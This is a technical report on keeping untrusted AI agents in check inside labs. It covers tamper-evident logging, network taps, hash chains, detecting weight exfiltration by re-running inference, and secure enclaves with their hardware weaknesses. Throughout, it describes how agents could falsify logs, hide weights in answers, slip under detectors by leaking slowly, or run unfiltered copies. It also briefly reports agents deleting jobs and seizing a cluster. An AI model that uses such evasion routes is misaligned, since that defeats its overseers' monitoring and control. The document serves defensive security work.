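An agent that gains control of a scheduler or a server's controller may also be able to change the records of what it did there. A log is useful if it captures everything relevant, if nobody can change its entries later, and if someone can tell what the entries mean. A log can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Tamper-proof storage wouldn't have helped when an unmonitored agent deleted other people's jobs on Anthropic's cluster, because there were no records to store. A complete copy of the traffic on a cable is of little use if it consists of encrypted packets that nobody can read.

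### Capturing traffic outside the host

Most logs come from software on the host that records logins, commands and opened files. The entries are easy to understand, but an agent with administrator rights can falsify them.

A network tap copies traffic from a cable without taking part in the communication. The simplest kind is an optical splitter like those in Greenblatt's proposal, but connected to a recording machine instead of a meter. The splitter has no processor and no settings, so code on the host can't switch it off.

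*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) points out that stock exchanges already rely on taps. Deutsche Börse, the German exchange operator, has installed dozens of programmable taps that mark messages with precise times. Regulators want complete records, and traders sometimes try to hide what they did. A lab that doesn't trust its agents similarly needs complete records of what they did, which the agents may try to hide.

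A tap records only the traffic on the cable it is attached to, so one on the cable that leaves the site would probably have recorded the attack on Hugging Face in July, but not the agents' takeover of one of OpenAI's internal clusters.

A recorder is more informative on the connection between the accelerators that run the model and the rest of the cluster, because there it receives each command before the sandbox runs it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a log at a similar point, the server through which all of a model's answers pass. But once a script that the agent wrote is running in the sandbox, its actions no longer pass through that connection, so the lab needs other taps or logs to record them.

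### Storage that nobody can rewrite

NIST's catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, includes keeping audit records on a physically different system from the one they describe, so that an attacker who takes over that system doesn't automatically get its records. A one-way link into the log store strengthens this separation, because an agent on the sending side can add entries but can't read, edit or delete them. The agent could still try to fill the store with junk entries, so the store needs spare room or a limit on how fast each machine can write.

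Another control in the catalog calls for storage media that can be written only once. NIST counts recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs, but not tapes, USB drives or rewritable discs, even those with a write-protection switch, because the switch can be turned off. By the same reasoning, an ordinary disk whose software blocks overwriting is only as trustworthy as that software.

The control also doesn't protect records before they reach the disc. If entries wait on the host for an hour, an agent there can change them during that time.

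Optical discs also hold little data. The largest Blu-ray discs hold 128 GB, and a 100-gigabit-per-second link running at full speed would fill one in about ten seconds. A lab can't store all its traffic on such discs, but it can store a short fingerprint of the traffic on them and keep the traffic itself on ordinary drives.

### A small hash chain

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint is computed from the new entry and the previous fingerprint, so the latest fingerprint depends on every entry so far.

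Simple arithmetic can stand in for a real hash function. Each new fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of the new entry's number and three times the previous fingerprint. The chain starts from 0.

| Original entry | Fingerprint | Altered entry | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent starts job 12 | 12 | Agent starts job 12 | 12 |
| Agent copies 50 files | 86 | Agent copies 5 files | 41 |
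| Agent ends job 12 | 70 | Agent ends job 12 | 35 |

Suppose the lab wrote the final fingerprint, 70, to a write-once disc, and an agent later changed "50 files" to "5 files" in the log. Anyone who recomputes the chain now gets 35 instead of 70 and knows that the log has changed. Without the copy on the disc, the agent could also have replaced the fingerprints, and the altered log would look valid.

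The chain can't reveal an event that never entered the log. If the logging software missed the copying, the chain would go straight from 12 to 48, and both fingerprints would be correct. An entry that was false when the software wrote it also passes the check.

An agent could also delete every log entry made since the lab last saved a fingerprint elsewhere. The lab should therefore save fingerprints often, which takes little storage. One SHA-256 fingerprint per second adds up to about 1 GB a year, so a single DVD can hold several years of them.

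The logging device can also sign each fingerprint, which proves the entry came from that device. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the signing key only on the device, out of reach of agents like those that obtained OpenAI's package-service key. They also suggest that every system that uses the log keep the fingerprints it has seen and check later that they are still in the log. An agent would then have to take over many machines to change old entries without being detected.

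The proposed log uses a Merkle tree, which organizes fingerprints of the records so that people can check one record without reading the others. According to the AI company Tinfoil (2026), Certificate Transparency and Sigstore use such trees. These are public registers of website certificates and software signatures, respectively.

### Checking answers by running the model again

A lab can check whether a model's output was logged correctly in the first place by running the model again on the same input and comparing the new output with the log entry.

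Rinberg and colleagues developed this method to counter an attacker who controls the server running the model and hides pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers. The attacker could be a person or an agent. A cap on outbound data has to let these answers through.

In one design, a server between the model and its users stores every input and output, along with the exact versions of the model and code. It also stores the seed, a number from which the software generates its random choices between words. A separate verification server with trusted copies of the model and code then recomputes a random sample of the outputs, and the security team investigates any large differences from the stored ones.

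A model gives every possible next token a score. In the sampling method that Rinberg and colleagues tested, the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The verification server can make the comparison because it can generate the same random numbers from the seed and determine which token the software should have picked.

The attacker must not be able to predict which answers the lab will check. The log must also match what was actually sent, because the check would find nothing wrong if the attacker could send an answer without logging it, or log an honest answer and send a different one. Rinberg and colleagues assume such a log, and a tap on the outgoing cable is one way to get closer to it.

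### Why an honest re-run can differ

Two runs with the same seed can produce different results even if neither was tampered with, because computers round as they add, so the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in different orders.

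A server handles requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the chip splits up its sums. Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason the same question gets different answers from the same service, since the batch size depends on how many other people are using the service.

Running the model on a different chip adds more variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the software picks different multiplication routines for different generations of chips. The chips' specialized matrix units also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways the manufacturer has not officially documented.

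The differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. But choosing a different token can change everything the model writes afterward, so a verification server that generated its own answer could end up with a completely different text after one harmless change.

Rinberg and colleagues avoid this by having the server read the stored answer instead of generating a new one. At each position, the server computes which token should have come next, given the stored text up to that point, so one flip counts as one mismatch.

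The server also estimates how likely rounding is to have caused each mismatch. If the expected token was barely ahead of the one sent, rounding is a good explanation. If it was far ahead, the server checks how highly the model had ranked the sent token. With a cutoff of eight, an unlikely token in the model's top eight counts as suspicious, and one ranked lower counts as dangerous.

This limits how much information an attacker can hide without being detected. If the check would accept N different tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ N bits, which is three bits for eight acceptable tokens and zero for one. In these experiments, rounding left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions.

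### How much hidden data the check removes

Rinberg and colleagues tested two Llama and two Qwen open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, while wrongly flagging about 0.01% of honest tokens. If a company sends out 1 TB of text a day, stealing a 1 TB model this way would take more than 200 days instead of one.

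The 200-fold slowdown probably overstates the benefit against a careful attacker. The theoretical maximum assumes that the attacker can send any token at any position, which would produce gibberish that a much simpler filter could catch. An attacker who has to write normal text starts from a lower rate. But the 0.5% is an upper bound, and a real attack might fall well below it. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker who also chooses the prompts can reduce the slowdown to about 100-fold.

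A ratio is also of little use for judging how much a very large site could leak. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs writing at full speed could leak a 1 TB model in under three days, if the attacker controlled all of its output.

False alarms are another difficulty. Even if only 0.01% of honest tokens trigger an alarm, about one in twenty honest 500-token answers will trigger at least one. The original paper lets each company decide how to combine the evidence from many answers.

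In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tried the simplest rule, which is to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token. On four models, the rule raised a false alarm in at least 98% of simulated honest runs of 250 answers. It also missed every attack by someone who didn't know the seed. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the original paper.

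The replacement test accumulates evidence over time. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer, by more than 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding doesn't easily explain and by slightly less than 1 otherwise. The test takes its expected rate of mismatches from honest traffic from the same model. If the score reaches 200, the lab gets an alarm. The chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the test runs.

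This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the software stay similar to those in the honest sample. All of these change constantly in a research cluster, so a lab would have to recalibrate often.

The new test caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed could do better by leaking slowly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the test caught none of them within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tried, about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, an attacker would need about a year and a half to leak a 1 TB model from a company that generates 1 TB of text a day, but could leak a 32-byte encryption key in about 8,400 tokens, or 17 long answers.

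A lab can also try to remove the rounding differences, so that any mismatch should raise an alarm. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an open-source program that can run a model and get the same output regardless of batch size. Cooper and colleagues got identical results across three generations of NVIDIA chips for a model's linear layers, which do most of its computation. Their method ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as the best earlier one. It doesn't cover some other parts of the model, whose results could still differ between chips.

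None of these methods detects a model that misbehaves on its own. If an untrusted agent writes a subtle flaw into a training script, the trusted copy of the same model will write the same flaw, so the two texts will match. Re-running the model can show that it wrote a command and that nobody replaced the command afterward. People or other monitors still have to judge whether the command was harmful.

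### Encrypted traffic

A tap on an encrypted connection records bytes that nobody can read without the key. It still shows when a machine communicated, with which address, and how much data it sent. That may be enough to notice a large transfer, but the tap can't distinguish a software update from stolen code of the same size.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting the recording device inside the site, behind the machine that removes the outer encryption, so that it records readable traffic. But an agent that took over the decrypting machine could send data out of the site without it passing through the device. A second tap on the outer cable would at least record that this traffic existed.

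If the traffic stays encrypted all the way to the servers, the device can fingerprint the encrypted version, and the operator can keep the session keys to decrypt the traffic later. The record then depends on the operator's computers again, and an agent that controls one of them might withhold its keys. The lab would notice a recorded connection without a key, but it might never learn what the connection carried. The stored keys also need strong protection, because they can decrypt everything the lab has recorded.

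### Storage, privacy and repeated computation

Storing a model's output is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 GPUs would produce about 1,260 petabytes of outgoing data a year. Hard drives for that amount would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the site. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that every token leaves in its own 200-byte package. Storing only the tokens, at two bytes each, would take about a hundredth of the space.

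Recording everything inside a cluster is much harder. One 100-gigabit-per-second link at full speed carries about a petabyte a day, and a large cluster has thousands of fast links. A lab would have to choose which links to record in full, such as those that carry agents' commands, and keep only summaries or fingerprints of the rest.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the stored data creates a privacy problem, especially if it includes users' conversations. Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting suspicious tokens under pseudonyms that change regularly, so that staff look at a user's account only after the count passes a limit. For a lab's own agents, secrecy matters more than privacy, because a complete log of their work would gather much of the lab's research know-how in one place and so be worth stealing.

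Repeating the computation takes less hardware time than doing it the first time. For short texts, reading an answer in one pass uses the hardware three to five times as efficiently as writing it. The lab also needs to check only a random sample. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99% chance of including at least one of them, whether there are a million answers a day or a billion.

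Sampling is much less effective for rare events. If only ten answers in a million are bad, the same 460 checks have less than a 0.5% chance of including one. This limitation is acceptable for detecting stolen weights, because a thief needs a very large number of answers to move them, but not for detecting a single leaked password.

Repeating a training experiment has no similar shortcut, because each step depends on the one before. Re-running part of an experiment generally takes about as much computation as that part did the first time, so a lab could probably repeat only a small share of its agents' research.

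### What is in use and what is only proposed

The basic parts are mostly established technology. The complete systems for AI are not.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Fiber splitters and programmable taps | In use, including at stock exchanges |
| Logs on a separate physical system | An established NIST control |
| Write-once discs for logs | An established NIST control, but an optional one |
| Hash trees | In use for website certificates and software signatures |
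| Repeatable model output | Available in open-source software |
| Checking answers by re-running | Tested on models with up to about 30 billion parameters |
| A gateway that fingerprints all of a site's traffic | Proposed |

NIST groups its controls into baselines according to how much damage a failure would do. Only the strictest baseline, High, includes separate storage for logs, and none includes write-once media. An organization could therefore meet the High baseline and still keep its logs on disks that an administrator can erase.

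Re-running may be closer to practical use than the published tests suggest. Rinberg et al. thank a colleague for insights from implementing the scheme "in real-world settings", but don't name the company or describe the results.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that would fingerprint all traffic entering or leaving a site and change its timing and technical details to remove hidden signals. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. So far they have run only a software simulation, at about 39 megabits per second, far below the speed of a datacenter link.

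*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* outlines a similar system and a plan for a prototype. The system would record fingerprints of encrypted traffic, then check randomly chosen outputs by recomputing them. The recomputation could take place inside a physical enclosure to keep the data confidential, or the operator could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a computation was correct without revealing the data. Such proofs are still far too slow for routine use. Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Llama 2.

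Both designs are meant for agreements between parties that don't trust each other, such as rival countries. A lab checking its own agents has an easier task because it owns the taps, the keys and the verification server, and can keep the agents away from them.

Version 0.1 of the draft standard for Security Level 5, by Thiergart and colleagues, adapts ten groups of NIST controls but leaves out the group on audit logs. Later versions are supposed to build on existing government baselines, so they will probably add ordinary logging requirements. It is still unclear whether they will require hardware that an agent with administrator rights can't override.

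## What secure enclaves do and whom they protect

On an ordinary server, whoever controls the operating system can read every program's memory. A lab can encrypt a model's weights on disk and on the network, but it has to decrypt them in memory before the chips can compute with them. An agent with administrator rights on the host could copy them from there.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a region of a chip whose memory the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. Confidential computing means running work inside secure enclaves so that the machine's operator can't read or alter it. The weight enclaves in the draft standard for Level 5 are isolated parts of a site that contain many machines. A lab can use both kinds of enclave.

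Secure enclave technology comes from cloud computing. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI lab Anthropic, describes three parties that don't trust one another: the owner of a model, the customer who sends it data and the company that runs the machines. A lab that runs its own models may be all three. It can still use secure enclaves against an agent that has taken over a host, because that agent has much the same powers as a dishonest cloud company.

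### From an encrypted file to a running model

Suppose a lab wants to run a model on a server with NVIDIA accelerators but doesn't trust the server's operating system. The lab first encrypts the model's weights, and can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary storage. The key stays in a key store, a separate system that applies rules about who may use it.

When the server starts, its hardware records a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads. The accelerator also refuses any firmware that NVIDIA hasn't signed. But *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a signature doesn't show that firmware is free of flaws or still approved, so the lab also needs the record of what loaded.

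The program that will run the model starts in a confidential virtual machine. The processor creates a temporary key for this virtual machine and uses it to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to its private memory, so the host's operating system can read only scrambled data there. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator instead leaves the data in its memory unencrypted and uses a firewall in the chip to keep the host out. The firewall also hides most of the chip's control settings. Gu and colleagues tested this by reading about four million addresses from the host, and 8% returned nonzero values in normal mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode.

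Data also travels between the processor and the accelerator over a connection that the host could monitor. The accelerator and its driver in the virtual machine therefore start by agreeing on secret keys. Each side encrypts its data and leaves it in a shared area of memory, where the other side collects and decrypts it. The host can read this area but can't decrypt the contents. With NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips and a suitable processor, the hardware can encrypt the connection itself, which is faster because it avoids the extra copying through shared memory.

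The lab checks whether these protections are switched on through attestation, in which a chip signs a report identifying its hardware and the software it started. An H100's report contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware. A checking program confirms that the signature traces back to a genuine NVIDIA chip and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of the certificates. It then compares the fingerprints with a published list of correct values, and the chip fails if any of them doesn't match. The processor supplies similar evidence about the virtual machine.

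Finally, the program sends the key store its attestation and a public key it has just created. If the fingerprints match approved software, the key store encrypts the key for the weights with that public key, so only this program can read it. The host passes these messages along without learning the key for the weights. The program then decrypts the weights inside the enclave, and the model can start answering.

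These protections reduce speed fairly little. In NVIDIA's own benchmark of a 397-billion-parameter model on Blackwell Ultra, reported in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. Attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to the post. It therefore shows which software started, but not whether someone has since exploited a flaw to take over that software, which by then already has the key.

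### Support in the accelerator, or a bridge to it

A secure enclave on the processor isn't enough for AI, because the accelerators do most of the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that include them. In the first, which comes in two versions, the accelerator has its own confidential computing features. In the second, the accelerator lacks these features or doesn't use them, and the lab attaches it to an enclave on the processor.

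| Design | How data reaches the accelerator | What the lab has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Support in the accelerator, used alone | Encrypted all the way, with the host only forwarding it | The accelerator |
| Support in the accelerator, plus an enclave on the processor | Decrypted in the processor's enclave, then encrypted again for the accelerator | Both chips and the program in the processor's enclave |
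| Bridge from an enclave on the processor | Unencrypted, over a connection that only the enclave may use | Both chips, the connection and the enclave's software |

The H100 belongs in the second row because its confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine on the processor. The bridge suits older accelerators, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it isn't fully secure, since the unencrypted connection might still leak information. In its simplest form, the whole virtual machine counts as the enclave, so the weights sit alongside an operating system and its services, with all their possible flaws.

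The first row is the most attractive against an agent that is good at finding software flaws, because even if the agent breaks into everything on the processor, it still has only encrypted data.

In every version, the program inside the enclave can read the weights, so the lab has to be able to trust that program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want it to do nothing except load a model and run it, and to use as little outside software as possible. The program needn't be secret, and they recommend letting all parties inspect its source code. They also suggest building it independently more than once and checking that the results are identical, because someone who controls the build machine could secretly add code.

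The build needs particular care in a lab where agents write infrastructure code, because if an agent altered the program before the lab recorded its fingerprint, every later attestation would confirm the altered version as the approved one.

### Keeping the operator out does not keep the workload in

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists NVIDIA's goals for confidential computing. The host should not be able to read or change the code and data in the virtual machine, and devices that intercept traffic on the connections should get no information from it. These goals all concern attackers outside the enclave and don't limit what the code inside may do. A program in an enclave can send data wherever the network allows, and the enclave protects even a harmful program if the lab has approved it.

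An AI agent's model computes inside the enclave, but the commands it writes run on other machines. The enclave can still protect the weights from the agent, because a model can't open its own weights like a file and some other program would have to fetch them. But the enclave doesn't restrict the text the model writes, so an instruction to delete a colleague's data can leave it just as an answer to a math question can.

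So the enclave can't replace a sandbox or an air gap. Whether it constrains an agent at all depends on what the lab puts inside it.

### Weights that only approved software can decrypt

The most useful protection secure enclaves offer against an agent is probably the rule for releasing the key that decrypts the model's weights. If an agent copies the encrypted weights and gets them out of the building, nobody can run them without the key. The lab should still treat this as a serious loss, because someone could keep the file until they obtain the key or break the encryption.

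The rule also helps against a model inside the building that starts a copy of itself with fewer safeguards. If the safeguards are part of the approved program, a version without them has a different fingerprint and doesn't get the key. But the fingerprint covers only software in the enclave. If the filter that reads the model's answers runs on another server, an agent might start the approved program and send them around the filter. Moving the filter into the enclave prevents this but puts more code next to the weights.

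An agent could also start extra copies of the approved program, and each copy would pass the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key store. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key store offline and connecting it only when a program has to decrypt the weights. If a person makes that connection by hand, an agent can't load another copy without someone's help.

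Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the key store's rules can in effect decrypt the weights. A cloud company's built-in key store is the most convenient choice, but an agent that took over the lab's administrator account there could change the rules. The lab can instead build a key store on its own machine, which takes skill to do securely, or run one inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for Levels 4 and 5 as effectively requiring a key store inside the enclave, although some enclaves have no permanent storage to keep a key in.

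When engineers find a flaw in an approved enclave program, the lab also has to withdraw that version's access to the key. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old version and exploit the flaw.

All of this is easier for a finished model than for one under development. The white paper covers only inference, which means running a trained model. Training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internals also need the weights, and each involves different programs that change often. A single unencrypted copy left over from training or in a backup would make the enclave nearly pointless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying such copies as soon as the encrypted version is ready or training inside secure enclaves from the start.

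### A monitor on a host the agent controls

A monitor that runs on the same host as the agent's code is normally as easy to tamper with as the host's logs. If it runs in a secure enclave, the host can't change the monitor's code or memory, and attestation lets other machines check that the right version started. The monitor can also hold a secret that the host can't copy, such as the key that signs log entries.

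The host still controls what reaches the monitor. It could hold back some commands or send fake ones. It can also stop the monitor, because confidential computing doesn't guarantee that a program keeps running. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the technology can't prevent attacks that cut off the network or the power.

Shutting down a key store is acceptable, since it only prevents further programs from getting the key. A monitor gives similar protection only if the agent's work stops whenever the monitor does. A lab with plenty of machines may do better to put the monitor on a separate one that the agent's code can't reach, and to save enclaves for cases where the monitor and agent have to share a host.

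### An enclave around the agent

If the agent's own sandbox runs in a secure enclave, the enclave protects the agent from the lab. Engineers normally check what a program is doing by pausing it, inspecting its memory or reading the hardware's performance counters. Secure enclaves disable these features because an operator could use them to spy on a customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this makes it "impossible to monitor or alter execution". NVIDIA's confidential mode also lets the server's management controller read only anonymous information about the accelerator's health. A network tap would record encrypted traffic.

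The lab could still shut the agent down, because whoever runs the host can always cut the power, but it would have to decide whether to do so without knowing what the agent was doing. Malware that uses enclaves to avoid detection is a precedent, and the white paper cites research on it from the security company Akamai.

An agent could get into this position by accident if a lab turned on confidential computing everywhere as a general security measure, or it could do so deliberately. According to Gu and colleagues, someone with access to the host can change the accelerator's confidential computing settings. The lab therefore has to control who may start an enclave and with what software, much as it controls who may start jobs.

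An approved enclave program can also write its own log and send it out, which restores some of the visibility the lab loses by using an enclave. In the white paper's design, the enclave communicates only through one fixed channel to the host, so the lab can inspect or limit the traffic there if the agent doesn't control the host. NVIDIA offers a development mode that keeps the encryption on but makes the performance counters available again. These measures make the agent easier to observe by reducing how much the enclave hides.

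### What the Level 5 draft asks of accelerators

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires accelerators in a weight enclave to protect the weights even if an attacker, or an agent, has taken over the host.

Each accelerator needs its own root of trust. The manufacturer embeds an identity key in the chip, and the host can't access the chip's key storage. Accelerators that work on the same model use their identities to authenticate one another before they exchange data, so they don't have to rely on a host to do it.

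The accelerator also controls which parts of its memory the host can read. It must block the host's access before decrypting anything, and may restore access only after encrypting the results. Host software must not be able to override this, whatever its privileges.

A large model runs on many chips at once, so data passing between accelerators has to be encrypted too. Support for this is recent. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, sends this data unencrypted, while Blackwell encrypts it among up to eight accelerators. NVIDIA says its Vera Rubin system extends confidential computing to a full rack, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among 72 accelerators and 36 processors.

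Finally, the accelerator may run only signed code. This includes its firmware and the small programs that each perform one step of a model's computation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. If an agent wrote a faster multiplication program, the lab would have to sign it before the accelerator could run it.

Signatures alone don't solve the problem, because a hostile host could combine approved steps in a harmful way. For example, it could use the normal steps of copying data and returning an answer to steal the weights by copying them into the answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that either the accelerator's firmware check that the steps run in an approved order, or the lab merge many steps into one larger program and verify that it doesn't leak anything. The lab can do the second without the chipmaker's help, but it may be more work.

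The draft also asks for repeated attestation, with a log that reveals tampering. Repeated checks should catch an accelerator that someone has restarted with different firmware, but they are less certain to catch an attacker who exploits a flaw in approved software while it runs.

Today's chips don't meet all of these requirements, which also include protection against physical tampering. Hardware features take years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues tell labs to negotiate them with chipmakers while a chip is still being designed. The sample tests on delivery should also confirm that the host can't read the protected memory.

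### A design that does not trust the host

Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a secure enclave on the processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. They point to *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024), a research design without such an enclave, which trusts only the accelerator and treats everything on the host as hostile, including its processor.

The model's owner and the user each agree on a secret key with the accelerator. The host copies the encrypted model and the encrypted question into the accelerator's memory, adds a list of tasks and tells the accelerator to start. The accelerator then cuts off the host's access to that memory and checks the tasks. If they are correct, it decrypts the weights and the question, computes the answer and encrypts it with the user's key. Only then can the host read the part of memory that holds the answer. Before the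 next question, the accelerator overwrites the previous question with zeros.

The check on the tasks is needed because a single operation can involve several of them. Multiplying two tables of numbers, for example, takes three: copying the tables in, multiplying them and copying the result out. A hostile host might add another task that copies some of the weights into the result. To prevent this, the model's owner supplies a code computed from the approved programs, in their proper order, using a secret key. If the host adds, removes or rearranges tasks, the code doesn't match, and the accelerator stops before it decrypts the weights.

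Dhar and colleagues built the design on a Huawei Ascend 910A by changing its firmware and software but not its hardware. With Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the design generally slowed answers by less than 0.1%. With a 125-million-parameter model, the slowdown was 16% for inputs of 50 tokens but under 1% for inputs of about 2,000. Larger models and longer inputs take longer to compute, while encryption adds little time, so the percentage slowdown is smaller.

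These results come from a model that fits on one accelerator with 32 gigabytes of memory. A frontier model needs many accelerators, so it would also need the encrypted links between them. The security analysis is informal and leaves out attacks that infer secrets from timing or power use. Anyone with a valid user key can also query the model as often as they like, which is enough to train an imitation of it. The team was based largely at Huawei, which makes the accelerator. A lab that buys its accelerators would need the manufacturer to make similar changes.

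Thiergart and colleagues call the approach promising, but they don't know whether accelerators that meet the draft's requirements will be available in time, or whether checking the order of tasks is practical for training and for research on a model's internals. A model that answers questions repeats nearly the same tasks every time, but researchers and their agents keep inventing new ones, and somebody would have to approve each new sequence.

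## Where current confidential computing falls short

A secure enclave usually depends on a processor from one company and an accelerator from another. Each company publishes a threat model, which describes the attacks its product should withstand. These threat models leave out several attacks that matter for model weights, and researchers have also found flaws in the defenses against attacks they include.

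### What the chipmakers exclude

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs a processor with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, the features that create confidential virtual machines. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA aims to stop software attacks and "basic physical attacks", but not sophisticated physical ones. One of NVIDIA's goals is to prevent a device inserted into the connection to a server's memory from leaking code or data.

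NVIDIA can't meet this goal alone, because the CPU, not the accelerator, encrypts the server's main memory, and Intel and AMD exclude such devices from their threat models. Nobody currently provides this protection, though a lab that read only NVIDIA's white paper could easily think it had it.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also depends on the CPU's enclave. A flaw in an Intel or AMD CPU can therefore expose weights on a Blackwell chip that works as designed.

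### Devices on the memory connection

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. WireTap and Battering RAM work on servers with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5.

| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Equipment cost | Guarantee lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX, which protects individual programs | The server's hardware and software | At most about $1,000 | Secrecy of the enclave's memory |
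| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | The motherboard and the host's software | Under €50 | Secrecy and integrity of the enclave's memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's attestation indirectly | The memory slots and the operating system's kernel | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of the enclave's memory, and trust in attestation |

The low cost of these attacks is probably the most important finding. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) note in *TEE.fail* that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from secondhand parts with tools a hobbyist might own. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) puts the cost of the two DDR4 attacks at $50 to $1,000.

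These attacks require control of the server's software as well as physical access. According to Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure*, the DDR4 researchers assumed full control of both the server's software and its hardware. Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel. An agent that had taken over a host could provide the software control, but a person would have to provide the physical access.

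The attacks all exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. Until the encryption key changes, the same data at the same memory address is always encrypted to the same result, which reveals patterns to anyone who can observe the memory. Chuang and colleagues trace this weakness to a design change that let Intel protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds that Intel's older version for personal computers resisted these attacks because it varied the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

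Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the problem in current chips. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel confirms that it still considers these attacks out of scope, and it told the researchers that an update couldn't change how the processor encrypts memory. AMD rules out fixes on the same grounds in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, on Battering RAM, and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), on TEE.fail. AMD has made an exception before, releasing updates in December 2025 for another flaw that requires physical access and was outside the threat model (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

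A lab can't rely on startup checks to find an interposer. The Battering RAM interposer can behave normally at first and begin interfering later, as its makers told The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven, where part of the team works, describes the attack as a sign that the underlying hardware design remains exposed despite the software fixes that followed an earlier attack in 2024. Someone therefore has to look inside the servers, and the draft standard for Level 5 calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterward.

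### Attestation that someone can forge

TEE.fail affects more than the server that someone opens. Chuang and colleagues took a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date and extracted a key that Intel's attestation depends on. The key let them sign false reports about any software on any machine. They also presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, so an AI program could pass the check while running without protection.

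Extracting an attestation key from a processor undermines the rule that only approved software gets the key to the weights. Suppose a lab's key store accepts reports from any genuine Intel processor. Someone could extract an attestation key from a server they bought, and an agent that obtained it could send the store a false report. The agent would still need a person's help, but that person would never have to enter the lab's building.

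A lab can close this gap fairly easily by giving the key store a list of the individual processors the lab owns and having it accept only those. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, and some blockchain services that rely on enclaves are adopting one. Keeping the list is easier for a lab, which can record each processor when it arrives, than for a service whose machines belong to strangers. With the list in place, an attacker would have to extract a key from one of the lab's own servers.

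### Flaws that software on the host can exploit

An agent that controls a host can exploit some flaws without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware describes one such flaw, Fabricked, in AMD processors. An attacker who controls the motherboard's firmware could use it to read a confidential virtual machine's memory undetected and to forge attestation reports.

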